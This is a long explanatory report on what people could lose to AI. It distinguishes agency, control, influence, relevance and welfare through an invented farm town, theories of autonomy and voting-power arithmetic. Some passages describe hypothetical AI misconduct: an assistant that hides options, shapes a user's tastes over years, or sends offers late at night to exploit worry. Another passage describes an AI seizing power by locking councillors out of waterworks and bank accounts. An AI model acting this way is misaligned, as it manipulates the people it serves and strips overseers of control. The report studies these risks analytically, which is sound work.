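# Agency, control, influence, relevance and welfare: what people could lose to AI

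## What are the five things people could lose to AI?

Disempowerment by AI is the loss of power that people may suffer as AI systems take over their work and decisions. Researchers discuss it in AI risk, political philosophy and the economics of automation, but they don't all mean the same thing by "power". It can mean a person's capacity to run their own life, a community's control over its affairs, an effect on events, or the bargaining strength that comes from being needed by others. Some writers also count a fall in living standards as disempowerment. People can lose one of these without losing the others, so a claim that AI will disempower people is hard to assess without knowing which loss it refers to.

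An invented town of 1,001 adults shows the difficulty. It has an elected council of five and a farm cooperative that employs most of the residents. Ten years ago the council and the cooperative put an AI system in charge of day-to-day management. The system chooses the crops, directs the machines, sells the harvest and sets the shifts. It also drafts the council's budget and water plan. Most residents consult the same system, through an assistant on their phones, about loans, schools, symptoms and quarrels with neighbours. The residents are now richer and healthier. The council still meets and votes, and it has passed every budget the system drafted.

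Two residents can agree on all the facts above and still disagree about whether AI has disempowered the town. One can point to her pay slip and her ballot and say that nobody has taken anything from her, while her neighbour can answer that nobody in town has really decided anything for years. They disagree mostly about which loss the word "disempowered" refers to. For some of the losses, though, these facts would not be enough to settle the matter even if they agreed on the word.

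### Five definitions, and what they say about the town

| | Definition | Test | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | A person's capacity to form aims, judge what serves them and act on that judgement | Can this person work out what she wants and how to get it, and then act? | A person |
| **Influence** | A person or group has influence over an outcome if it would have been different, or differently likely, had they acted otherwise | Would it have made a difference if they had acted otherwise? | Either |
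| **Control** | A person or group controls an outcome if it follows what they want, because they want it, and would have followed other wants too | Had they wanted something else, would they have got that instead? | Either; a group that has it through shared procedures, such as votes, laws and markets, has collective control |
| **Relevance** | How much others would lose if a person or group withdrew its work, money or cooperation | What would others lose if these people stopped cooperating? | Either |
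| **Welfare** | How well a life goes for the person who lives it | Is this life going well for the person living it? | A person |

Welfare is the easiest to check in the town, at least roughly. Richer and healthier people tend to live better lives, so the residents have probably gained. But most accounts of a good life include more than income and health, and a resident who misses having a say may be worse off in a way her income and health don't reflect.

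Relevance declines much more. If the cooperative's workers had walked out in harvest week ten years ago, the crop would have rotted, and the buyers in the city would have had a strong reason to settle. Now machines would bring the crop in anyway, and the buyers would lose nothing. The workers' labour is hardly needed, and they draw their pay because the cooperative's rules entitle members to it. They may have other things to withhold, such as land. If the residents own it and can refuse its use, the buyers would lose the crop, so owning land preserves some relevance for as long as courts uphold the title.

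Influence is harder to establish. Suppose three of the five councillors had voted against last year's budget. If the system would then have drafted a different one, the council had influence over the budget. If an emergency clause in the management contract would have put the rejected budget into effect anyway, the council had no influence, at least through that vote. An observer can't tell which is true from ten years of approvals. Influence also doesn't require intention. A resident who accidentally burns down the barn with a dropped cigarette has a great deal of influence over that year's harvest.

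He does not control the harvest, though, because he did not want a fire. People control an outcome only if it matches what they want and would still have matched if they had wanted something else. The council wanted good budgets and got them, but this is poor evidence that it is in control. A council that approves whatever it receives would have the same record, provided that the drafts were good. We could tell the two apart only by knowing what happens when the council wants something that the system rates as a bad idea, such as a smaller farm with more people working on it, and the council has never tried this.

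Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, arrive at a similar definition. For them, a person or group is in control when it can set itself goals within its reach and reliably achieve them, and a goal that would come about anyway does not count. That last condition rules out cases like the sunrise. People who want the sun to rise get their wish every morning and control nothing. By the same reasoning, a council that would have had a sound budget whatever it did is not in control of the budget. They also list what control takes in practice:

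- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

The town could fail on any one of these and still meet the others. If the councillors learn about the wells only from the system's summaries, their sensing is no better than those summaries. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, and a mass of machine-written petitions could similarly leave a small council unable to function.

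Whether people have lost agency has to be judged one resident at a time, and the answers will differ. One farmhand has used her assistant to learn bookkeeping and now runs a business, while another no longer forms a view on anything before asking his assistant. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of capacities that each come in degrees: representing one's situation and options, having goals, attaching expected value to the options, choosing, planning over time, and learning from outcomes. On this view, people seldom lose agency all at once. The second farmhand may plan as well as he ever did but have stopped learning, because the mistakes he sees are no longer his own.

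Losing a skill does not always mean losing agency, either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Their test is whether the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. The same test seems right for agency.

A person has autonomy, as well as agency, when her decisions are her own. Suppose a resident forms aims, weighs her options and acts with great competence, but her assistant talked her into those aims. She still seems to have agency, but her autonomy is in doubt. Chai and Railton treat autonomy as a seventh capacity, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without external control or intervention. Philosophers have other theories of what makes a decision one's own, and they disagree about how taking advice affects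 autonomy.

### Persons and groups

"The town's welfare" is shorthand for the welfare of the people in it, because a town has no life of its own that could go well or badly. Whether a group can have agency is less clear. Chai and Railton point out that an organised group of agents can also be capable of agency in its own right, and Chin and colleagues count companies and even loose research communities among the things that can set goals. The definition above still limits agency to persons, because people's worries about a group are mostly about whether it gets what it collectively wants, which collective control already covers.

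A group's influence, control or relevance can be greater or less than the sum of its members' shares. Before the machines came, the cooperative could have replaced any one farmhand within a week, so each had little relevance alone, but all of them together could stop the harvest. Conversely, every resident may control what happens in her own kitchen and garden while the town as a whole has no control over its water. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A claim that the town has lost control therefore needs to specify which people have lost it, and over what.

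### The same words in other authors

Researchers on AI risk use different terms, so they would judge the town differently. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call people disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Within the economy, they distinguish relative disempowerment, where people keep considerable wealth but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. If the town fits either definition, it fits relative disempowerment.

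Sharma and colleagues measure something much narrower. They are interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations with an AI assistant, so they define it for one person in one situation. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone who wants to save a local forest is short of time and has an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her position. She has acted against her values on this occasion, even though she is still capable of writing a good comment herself. They also allow that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation, so a resident of a town with no collective control could consistently pass their test.

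Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power, where power over someone means the ability to get her to do what she otherwise would not.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

Legitimacy matters in the first because power over others is often harmless. A basketball coach who decides on training and positions, with the team's consent and for its benefit, doesn't disempower the players. Whether the town's system is like the coach depends on what the residents agreed to and whether they could withdraw their consent.

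The word "agency" causes the most confusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways in which AI might end or cripple civilisation, considers a scenario in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence, perhaps while keeping their formal authority. It represents this with an index of "effective human agency" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong human influence. By the table's definitions, this is an index of influence, and it doesn't specify how people share that influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) equates disempowerment with loss of power. It measures the loss as the gap between what a person could have attained at the start and what is actually attained, and it requires the measure to capture "steering, not luck", which is close to control.

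Chin and colleagues observe that most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean the failure to constrain an AI system, but they themselves use it to mean people's failure to get what they care about. For example, the town's engineers might be able to switch the system off at any moment while the council has no workable way to run the farm without it. From here on, this report uses the five words as the table defines them, even when discussing authors who use them differently.

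### Sudden and gradual routes, and structural risk

Writers on AI risk describe two ways in which AI could take power from people. One is a sudden seizure. In the argument that Bales examines, AI systems that pursue goals would tend to seek power because resources such as money and technology help with almost any goal, and they might succeed once they were numerous, highly capable and embedded in armies and economies. The other is gradual replacement, in which firms, governments and households hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and people lose influence even though no AI system tried to take it. Kulveit and colleagues make this case for the economy, culture and the state. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a similar line between "decisive" and "accumulative" catastrophes, but her slow route ends in a collapse, set off by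 some trigger after many smaller harms have weakened society. In the town, a seizure would happen on a particular night, when the system locked the council out of the waterworks and the bank accounts, whereas gradual replacement would have no single moment when the council lost control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual accounts are too smooth because, in his reading, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice, organise and fight back. The town's residents might well cancel the contract after one bad harvest. This is a reasonable objection to how likely the gradual route is, but its strength depends on how much leverage the residents still have. If nobody needs their work, threatening to strike would put little pressure on anyone.

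Gradual accounts usually rely on the idea of structural risk, meaning harm that comes from incentives and institutions and can occur without a faulty or hostile system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea because analysts had been sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so had mostly looked at the final cause in a sequence. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent though disputed reading this helped to bring about the war, even though the railways worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

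The categories overlap in practice. An accident can have a structural cause, as when an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later applied the term "structural" to the rapid integration of AI across industries.

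"Structural" describes the cause of a loss and "gradual" its pace, so a structural loss can also be fast. Mobilisation in 1914 took days, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is a nuclear crisis in which states strike early because they fear that AI has made their weapons insecure. The town's loss was both structural and gradual. If neighbouring cooperatives had already switched to AI management and cut their prices, a council that insisted on human managers would have lost the buyers within a few seasons. Voters could have replaced all five councillors, but the new ones would have faced the same prices.

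## When is a decision still one's own if an AI advised on it or made it?

Suppose machines take over the last of the picking, and a woman from the harvest crew asks her assistant what she should do next. It recommends a supervisor's job at the cooperative's packing plant. She might also have liked a traineeship with the vet in the next town, which was open that week. She takes the plant job, it suits her, and she earns more than she did. The assistant could have got her there in several ways:

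- **Informs:** It lists every opening, with pay and hours, and answers her questions.
- **Ranks:** It gives the same list with the plant at the top and its reasons underneath.
- **Hides:** It leaves out the vet, because it predicts that she would be happier at the plant.
- **Shapes:** For ten years it has chosen the articles, courses and people it puts in front of her, and she has come to like steady indoor work. It lists every opening accurately, and she picks the plant without hesitating.
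- **Accepts:** Three years ago she told it to accept any offer that met certain terms on pay, hours and distance. It accepts this one, and she finds out on Monday morning.

She ends up in the same job and likes it equally in every version, so we can't tell from her welfare whether the decision was hers. Most people would say it was hers if the assistant only informed her. Many would have doubts about the last three versions, with different doubts about each.

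Theories of autonomy offer ways to explain these doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions that philosophers have proposed into two families. Competency conditions require that a person can reason, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values she acts on are in some sense her own. The woman is competent in all five versions, so most of the disagreement is about authenticity. On the account in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, she only needs to be able to assess her desires critically. If authenticity required people to create their desires from nothing, nobody would be autonomous.

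### Endorsing one's own desires

People have desires about their desires. A man may crave a cigarette and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. He compared three addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates it and fights it, another never considers whether he wants to have it, and the third is delighted with it and would try to restore it if it faded. The first can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The third couldn't resist either, but he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, but later philosophers turned the idea into a theory of autonomy, on which a decision is mine if I endorse the desire behind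 it.

The standard objection is that a second-order desire is just one more desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why someone couldn't be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the second addict is to his craving. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to give it authority, the third needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so someone who wholly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can refuse to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson thought this arbitrary, and added that it makes commitment, rather than the ranking of desires, the source of authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness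 or resistance. This ends the regress without another layer of desire, but a person can also be satisfied with her motives because somebody arranged for her to be.

Watson preferred to look at what people value, meaning the ends and principles that a person would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good life. These can conflict with desires that come only from upbringing. For example, a person may be reluctant to move away from her family without thinking the reluctance justified. She can give up any of her values from the standpoint of the others, but she can't step back from all of them at once and still have a standpoint, so there is no further regress. Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed deliberation. People mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing, as someone reading a list of jobs surely does, and only rarely ask which of their desires should win.

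Neither view easily handles manipulated endorsement. Someone who can tamper with a desire can also tamper with the endorsement of it, or with the values behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises the possibility of a manipulator who makes a person's endorsements highly responsive to reasons, so that nothing in her thinking would look wrong. Frankfurt accepted part of this consequence. In a footnote he imagined that another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and held that both the addict and that person could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick two switches for the same light at the same moment, each of whom is fully responsible for its going on. But a person may be responsible for a choice that was not autonomous. We could hold the woman to her contract with the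 plant and still think that her assistant had manoeuvred her into it.

### How she came to want it

One repair is to add a condition on how the endorsement came about. Dworkin holds in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he put more weight on the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them.

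It is hard to say which influences break the constraints. Hypnosis does and ordinary schooling doesn't, but some schools indoctrinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy notes the difficulty of separating the two kinds of influence without relying on the idea of autonomy that the theory is supposed to explain. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly not be autonomous.

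John Christman's theory relies on the person's own judgement. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) summarises it as holding that a desire or decision is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. In earlier work, Christman also considered how the person came to have the desire. Together, these ideas suggest telling the woman how she came to want the plant job, letting her think it over, and seeing whether she still regards the wish as hers.

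Critics answer that manipulation can corrupt the reflection too. If an assistant has spent ten years teaching someone to trust it, she may feel no alienation when she learns what it did. Defenders reply that the reflection must also be free of distorting factors, such as whatever keeps her from questioning the assistant. They then have to explain what distorts reflection, which is a smaller version of the problem they started with. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, treats Frankfurt's structural view and the procedural views of Dworkin and Christman as different responses to the regress, and argues that neither accounts well for the dynamics of how people attribute autonomy to one another.

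### Options and social standing

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) puts more weight on a person's situation. For Raz, an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Two of his examples show why endorsing one's choices isn't enough. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive, but can decide little beyond when to eat and sleep. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, and staying alive takes all her thought and strength. The man has only trivial choices and the woman can attend only to survival, so neither is shaping a life, however willingly they make each choice.

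Critics can object that nobody can say how many options are adequate. A nun in an enclosed order has few options and may not feel she lacks any. Defenders can answer that the variety of options matters more than their number, that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a woman who chose the convent over other lives exercised her autonomy in choosing it. The independence condition is also open to objection because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, "independence" has no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of independence self-rule requires.

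On relational theories, a person's autonomy consists partly in her relationships with other people. Marina Oshana and some others argue that autonomy requires substantive independence, meaning that other people must not constrain a person as she forms her desires and plans. On this view, someone who lives under another's command lacks autonomy even if she entered that life freely. Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and Paul Benson connect autonomy with self-respect and self-trust. A person whom others have taught to distrust her own judgement may reason well and still lack a point of view of her own.

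The main complaint about substantive independence is that it isn't neutral between ways of life. If a freely chosen life of obedience can't be autonomous, the concept favours the lives that liberal philosophers approve of. This matters in practice because autonomy also protects people from paternalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people have counted members of oppressed groups as non-autonomous because social constraints kept them from meeting some criterion. That judgement could become an excuse for deciding on their behalf. Defenders of relational theories reply that a purely procedural account misses what people value in autonomy, and that a modest substantive account could rest on values that reasonable people with different ways of life can share. They can also say that someone's lack of independence is a reason to change her circumstances but doesn't justify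 overruling her.

### Six theories and five versions of the job

None of these philosophers discussed the packing plant. The verdicts below are inferences from their theories, and defenders of those theories might dispute some of the verdicts.

| Theory | Informs | Ranks | Hides | Shapes | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement** | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers, if she still endorses the instruction |
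| **Endorsement reached independently** | Hers | Hers | Doubtful | Not hers, if the shaping bypassed her judgement | Hers, if she gave the instruction freely and still endorses it |
| **A history she would not reject** | Hers | Hers | Depends on her reaction when she learns of it | Depends on her reaction when she learns of it | Hers, if she would not disown the result |
| **Abilities, options and independence** | Hers | Hers | Not fully hers | Not hers, if the shaping was manipulation | Hers, if she had adequate options and can withdraw the instruction |
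| **Substantive independence** | Hers, if she can safely ignore the assistant | Hers, if she can safely ignore the assistant | Not hers | Not hers | Not hers, unless she can easily withdraw the instruction |
| **Self-trust** | Hers | Hers, if she trusts herself enough to disagree | Hers, unless she has learned to doubt herself | Not hers, if she has stopped trusting her own judgement | Hers, if she delegated for convenience and not from self-doubt |

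All the theories except the substantive view agree about informing and ranking. On the substantive view, how free her choice is depends on her position, even when the system only gives her plain information. The system that advises her also sets the cooperative's shifts. If workers who ignore its suggestions tend to get the night shift, her choice is less free than it looks, even if its list of options is honest.

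When the assistant hides the vet, the endorsement theory surprisingly still counts the decision as her own, because she is moved by a wish for steady work and is happy to be. Ignorance alone doesn't seem to prevent self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks her unfaithful, and who is still the author of what he does. The same entry also gives an opposing argument. If I authorise one action only because I wrongly believe that it doesn't amount to another, there is a sense in which I haven't authorised what I am doing. Taking the plant job that week meant passing up the vet, and she never agreed to that. Both points can be right, because she decided to take the plant job, but only after the assistant had decided between the plant and the vet.

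The sharpest disagreement is over the assistant that shaped her tastes. On a strict endorsement theory, it doesn't matter where her tastes came from. Defenders of the theory can point out that parents, friends and advertisers routinely shape people's tastes, and that if this were enough to disqualify a decision, nobody would have made a decision of their own. Their opponents have to say what was different about the assistant. Perhaps it worked where she couldn't see it, for ten years, with little competition from other influences. Parents do some of this too, but as children grow up they usually meet people who disagree with their parents, and can look back on how they were raised.

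On Christman's theory, we would show her the record of those ten years and see how she reacts. One woman might not mind and another might feel sick, so the same treatment could leave the first with a decision of her own but not the second. This is an odd way to judge the assistant's conduct, but a less odd way to find out whose decision it was.

In the last version, unlike the others, she does nothing on the day, but the decision may still be her own. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, and people commonly treat this as a way of governing himself. But he wanted to overrule his later self, whereas the woman only wanted to save herself some trouble. If she no longer wants indoor work, there is no reason to hold her to the old instruction, since people can govern themselves by abandoning their plans as well as by keeping them. It also matters how much the instruction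 settled. "Accept anything within ten miles that pays at least this much" leaves the assistant little to decide, while "accept anything suitable" leaves it nearly everything.

In his work on consent and on preferences that people adapt to their circumstances, Enoch distinguishes autonomy as non-alienation from autonomy as sovereignty, which is how much control a person has over her life. The job that the assistant accepted may fit her values perfectly, so that she isn't alienated from it. She has still lost some sovereignty, because it settled a major question in her life while she was thinking about other things.

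### How philosophers have applied the theories to AI

Prunkl argued in 2022 that policy documents on AI call for respect for autonomy but mean different things by it. A European expert group wanted to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. Other guidelines were meant to preserve people's power to decide, which for the passenger of a driverless car might mean authority over most of its functions. Prunkl traces the confusion to two aspects of autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having beliefs, values and motives that do not come from manipulative or distorting influences. Agency, in Prunkl's usage, is the ability to act on them with meaningful options available, so it depends on a person's circumstances as well as her own capacities.

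AI can threaten authenticity by manipulating or deceiving people, or by leading them to adapt their preferences to whatever a recommendation system shows them. Prunkl lists lost opportunities, lost freedoms, lost competence to decide and well-meant paternalism as threats to agency. The assistant that hides the vet harms both authenticity and agency, since it gives the woman a false picture of her choices and takes one away. The distinction matters more for the other versions, because they need different remedies. Requiring her to confirm every job offer would deal with the standing instruction but not with the ten years of shaping. Prunkl's later paper, *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, adds that adaptive preferences have received much less attention than online manipulation, and separates AI systems that people use as tools from those that take on the role of an agent. An assistant that lists jobs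 is close to a tool, but one that accepts a job acts in her place.

Prunkl also concludes from Christman's theory that developers should test whether users still endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect critically, because watching what users do can't show whether a system manipulates them. This test would work well for the hidden traineeship, because someone could tell her about the vet and ask whether she still endorses her decision. It would work less well for the shaped tastes, since her reflection would draw on the same ten years that formed them.

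Many AI safety researchers aim for systems that do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this standard isn't sufficient, because a system can also satisfy people's intentions by changing them. They simulated simple learning agents that received recommendations from a truthful and non-coercive AI, and found that small random biases could still grow. When the AI could affect the agents' values, it changed their goals drastically, even with ten to a hundred times less influence than other sources had. The simulations show that an honest adviser can cause drift, but they aren't evidence of how fast a real person's tastes would drift, because the agents lacked influences such as boredom and arguments with family. Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard limits on how far a system may influence values. They also concede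 that people might be safer and better off with AI systems that chose goals for them, so their case is more about agency than welfare.

The newest work mostly builds on one of these theories without settling the disputes between them. Chai and Railton's definition of autonomy, which stresses freedom from external control or intervention, is closest to Raz's independence condition and has a similar difficulty, because much depends on what counts as intervention. Sharma and colleagues need a notion of authenticity to judge whether a person's values are her own. They look at one conversation at a time, so they could notice an assistant telling the woman today that she ought to value security, but would probably miss ten years of selecting what she reads.

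### Good advice that she always follows

Now suppose the assistant only informs the woman and ranks her options, and its advice is good. She has followed it every time for ten years, on work, money, health and friends. It has never deceived her, and she could always have said no.

One view is that a person who follows an AI's advice has lost nothing. To act at all, she has to treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this holds even if she judges only that she should follow someone's advice. Plenty of people do whatever their doctor recommends, and nobody thinks they have given up control of their lives. But the same entry warns that this authority can be a mere formality, like that of a president whose army dictates which laws to approve.

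Residents who rely on the assistant can resemble Frankfurt's addicts. One hates relying on it but can't stop, another has never thought about whether to rely on it, and a third is glad to. The endorsement theory counts the third resident's decisions as her own. They may be, but the theory leaves out whether she would notice if the advice went wrong. Her record of agreeing with the assistant can't show that, just as the council's record of approving budgets couldn't. Someone could test it by slipping in a few bad recommendations, with her consent, and seeing whether she objects.

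Even then, failing to object would be hard to interpret. If the assistant has been right far more often than she has, deferring to it without checking may be her best policy, and a sensible person might adopt it after some thought. It then matters whether she can still revise the policy. To do that, she needs a way to find out how the advice has worked out without relying on the assistant, and enough judgement to make sense of what she finds. Years of deferring can erode that judgement, as they did for the farmhand who stopped learning. Following good advice every time therefore needn't make any single decision less hers, but it can gradually leave her unable to judge the adviser, and her agreement then means much less.

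### Persuasion and manipulation

An adviser can change someone's mind without wronging her. The assistant might persuade her by pointing out that the plant's shifts match her daughter's school hours. But suppose it has learned that she agrees to things late at night, when she worries about the rent, and it sends the offer at eleven at night. Most people would call this manipulation, even if every word in the message is true.

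Prunkl describes manipulation as external and often covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. It doesn't have to be covert, since a relative who sulks until he gets his way is manipulating people openly. Appealing to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative either. If the woman's mother is ill and the plant is five minutes from her house, it is fair to remind her of that, even though it will upset her, because her worry bears on the choice. But bringing up the rent at eleven at night exploits a weakness, because the rent is no more relevant then than it was at noon and she is less able to think about it.

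This suggests that persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, while manipulation gets around her weighing of them. Raz similarly says that coercion takes away a person's options, whereas manipulation distorts how she reaches decisions and forms preferences. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if she understood how it worked. The point about school hours would still work, but the late message probably wouldn't, because once she knew why it came at eleven she would wait until morning. The test isn't perfect, since a person may see how a trick works and fall for it anyway. She may also ask for the trick. If she tells the assistant to nag her about job applications because she knows she puts them off, the assistant is carrying out her own plan when it nags her.

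Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* draws a similar distinction between two attitudes. We can treat someone as a party to a relationship, whom we may argue with, resent or thank, or we can take an "objective" attitude and treat them as something to manage, handle, cure or train. Strawson wrote that we can negotiate with a person we see wholly in the second way, but we cannot reason with them. A manipulator handles people in this sense even when his intentions are kind, which is why the well-meaning assistant that hides the vet is still objectionable. An assistant that could manipulate someone but never does raises a separate worry, about domination.

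It is unclear whether manipulation requires intent. Robert Noggle's 1996 article *Manipulative Actions*, which Prunkl cites for the definition, describes manipulation as intentionally leading others away from what the manipulator regards as good thinking or feeling. An AI system may have no such view. If its developers train it to raise the share of recommendations that users accept, it may settle on eleven o'clock by trial and error, without anyone having planned to exploit users' worries.

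This makes little difference to the woman's autonomy. Strawson observed that when someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as when he does it out of malice, but I resent only the malice. If the assistant found her weak hour by trial and error, the decision is no more hers than if a manager at the plant had chosen the time. She has less reason to resent anyone, except perhaps the developers who rewarded the system for her acceptances without checking how it got them.

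## What is the difference between influencing an outcome, controlling it and being lucky?

People often cause things that nobody intended. One evening a technician at the cooperative goes home without closing a hand-operated irrigation valve, which the AI system can't monitor. By morning the water has ruined the strawberries in the lower field. The cooperative misses a delivery, the buyer signs with a farm further south, and the packing plant drops its night shift.

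The technician influenced all of this. The loss of the shift depended counterfactually on the open valve, meaning that if he had closed it, the plant would have kept the shift. Suppose the buyer was already thinking of leaving, and the missed delivery raised the chance of that from 20% to 60%. The technician still influenced the buyer's decision, even though the buyer might have left anyway.

The test can mislead when causes duplicate each other. If a colleague had left another valve open, and the water from either would have flooded the field, neither man alone would have made a difference, even though the field would have stayed dry with both valves shut. Someone who applied the test only to each man separately could conclude that neither influenced a flood they caused together. The same is true of a unanimous council vote, where no single member could have changed the result.

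The technician controlled the valve but not the night shift, just as the resident with the cigarette did not control the harvest. Even if he had wanted to end the shift, he probably would not have thought of starting with the strawberries. Influence usually extends further than control because people can affect things without foreseeing how, but to control something they need at least a rough idea of what their actions will do.

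### Success, luck and decisiveness

People can also get what they want without influencing the outcome. Brian Barry's *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), as quoted in *Power and Luck*, defines luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. Success, the probability of getting what you want if you try, is the sum of the two. Luck in this sense needn't involve chance. A resident whose neighbours all share her tastes is lucky, because the town will suit her whether or not she goes to meetings.

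The council shows how the quantities relate. Go back to the time before the AI system, when five councillors voted yes or no on, say, a new well. Assume that they vote independently and that each is as likely to be on one side as the other. For any one councillor, the other four can then vote in 16 equally likely ways:

| How many of the other four agree with her | Ways this can happen | What happens |
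|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | She wins, and would have won without voting |
| 3 | 4 | She wins, and would have won without voting |
| 2 | 6 | She wins because of her vote |
| 1 | 4 | She loses |
| 0 | 1 | She loses |

Her vote decides the outcome in 6 cases out of 16, a probability of 0.375. She gets what she wants in 11 out of 16, or 0.6875, and in five of those 11 cases she would have got it however she voted.

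Barry would put her decisiveness lower than 0.375. If she stayed at home and the council settled ties by tossing a coin, she would get her way in the five cases where most of the others agree with her and in half of the six ties. That makes 8 out of 16, so her luck is 0.5. Voting raises her chances to 0.6875, and Barry counts only this gain of 0.1875 as decisiveness. The gain is half of 0.375 because the coin would have given her half of the ties anyway. Her success is therefore 0.5 plus half of 0.375. Later work on voting mostly uses the measure that gives 0.375. Freixas and Pons, in *Similarities and differences between Success and Decisiveness*, treat decisiveness as an extension of the Penrose-Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. From here on, decisiveness means the probability that the outcome depends on a person's own choice.

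Freixas and Pons also prove that success and decisiveness rank the members of a voting body in the same order if the probability of a voting pattern depends only on how many people are on each side. But a member's success can rise while her decisiveness falls when circumstances change. Suppose the councillors become more alike, so that each colleague agrees with her 80% of the time. Her success rises to about 0.97 because she wins nearly every vote, and her decisiveness falls to about 0.15 because most results would have been the same without her vote.

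If an AI manager takes over the decisions and gives her what she wants 95% of the time without asking her, her success is 0.95 and her decisiveness is zero. In Barry's terms, she has become very lucky and lost all her power over these decisions.

If she cares only about results, she should be pleased, because she used to lose five votes in 16 and now loses one decision in 20. Standard economic theory supports this attitude. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that the theory values a set of options by the one the consumer picks, so a consumer who loses every option except the best counts as no worse off. Sen doubts that this is reasonable, because having a choice may matter in itself. A more practical worry is that her 95% success rate describes only how the manager has treated her so far. Whether she keeps succeeding, particularly if she changes her mind, depends on why she has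 been getting what she wants.

*Power and Luck* criticises writers who say that people favoured by social institutions are lucky to get what they want without trying. It argues that luck in this sense explains nothing and leaves out the politics. The same complaint would apply in the town if the manager satisfied landowners 99% of the time and farmhands 80%. Somebody chose the manager's objectives, so it would be odd to attribute the difference to luck. This objection doesn't make Barry's arithmetic wrong, but it means the arithmetic can only be the start of an inquiry.

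Political scientists face the same problem with real institutions. Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, compared what the European Parliament wanted with what it got. The comparison alone could not show whether Parliament had prevailed through its own power or because other institutions held similar positions, so they used models of the legislative process to judge. They concluded that Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that gives it a share in making the law, but that some of its apparent influence was luck.

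### Three managers with the same record

At least three kinds of AI manager could give the councillor her 95%:

- **The like-minded manager** has aims of its own, which happen to match what most residents want.
- **The obliging manager** works out what residents want and does that, and adjusts when they change their minds. Nothing obliges it to do this, and nobody can remove it.
- **The replaceable manager** also follows what residents want as it changes, and they can dismiss it if it stops.

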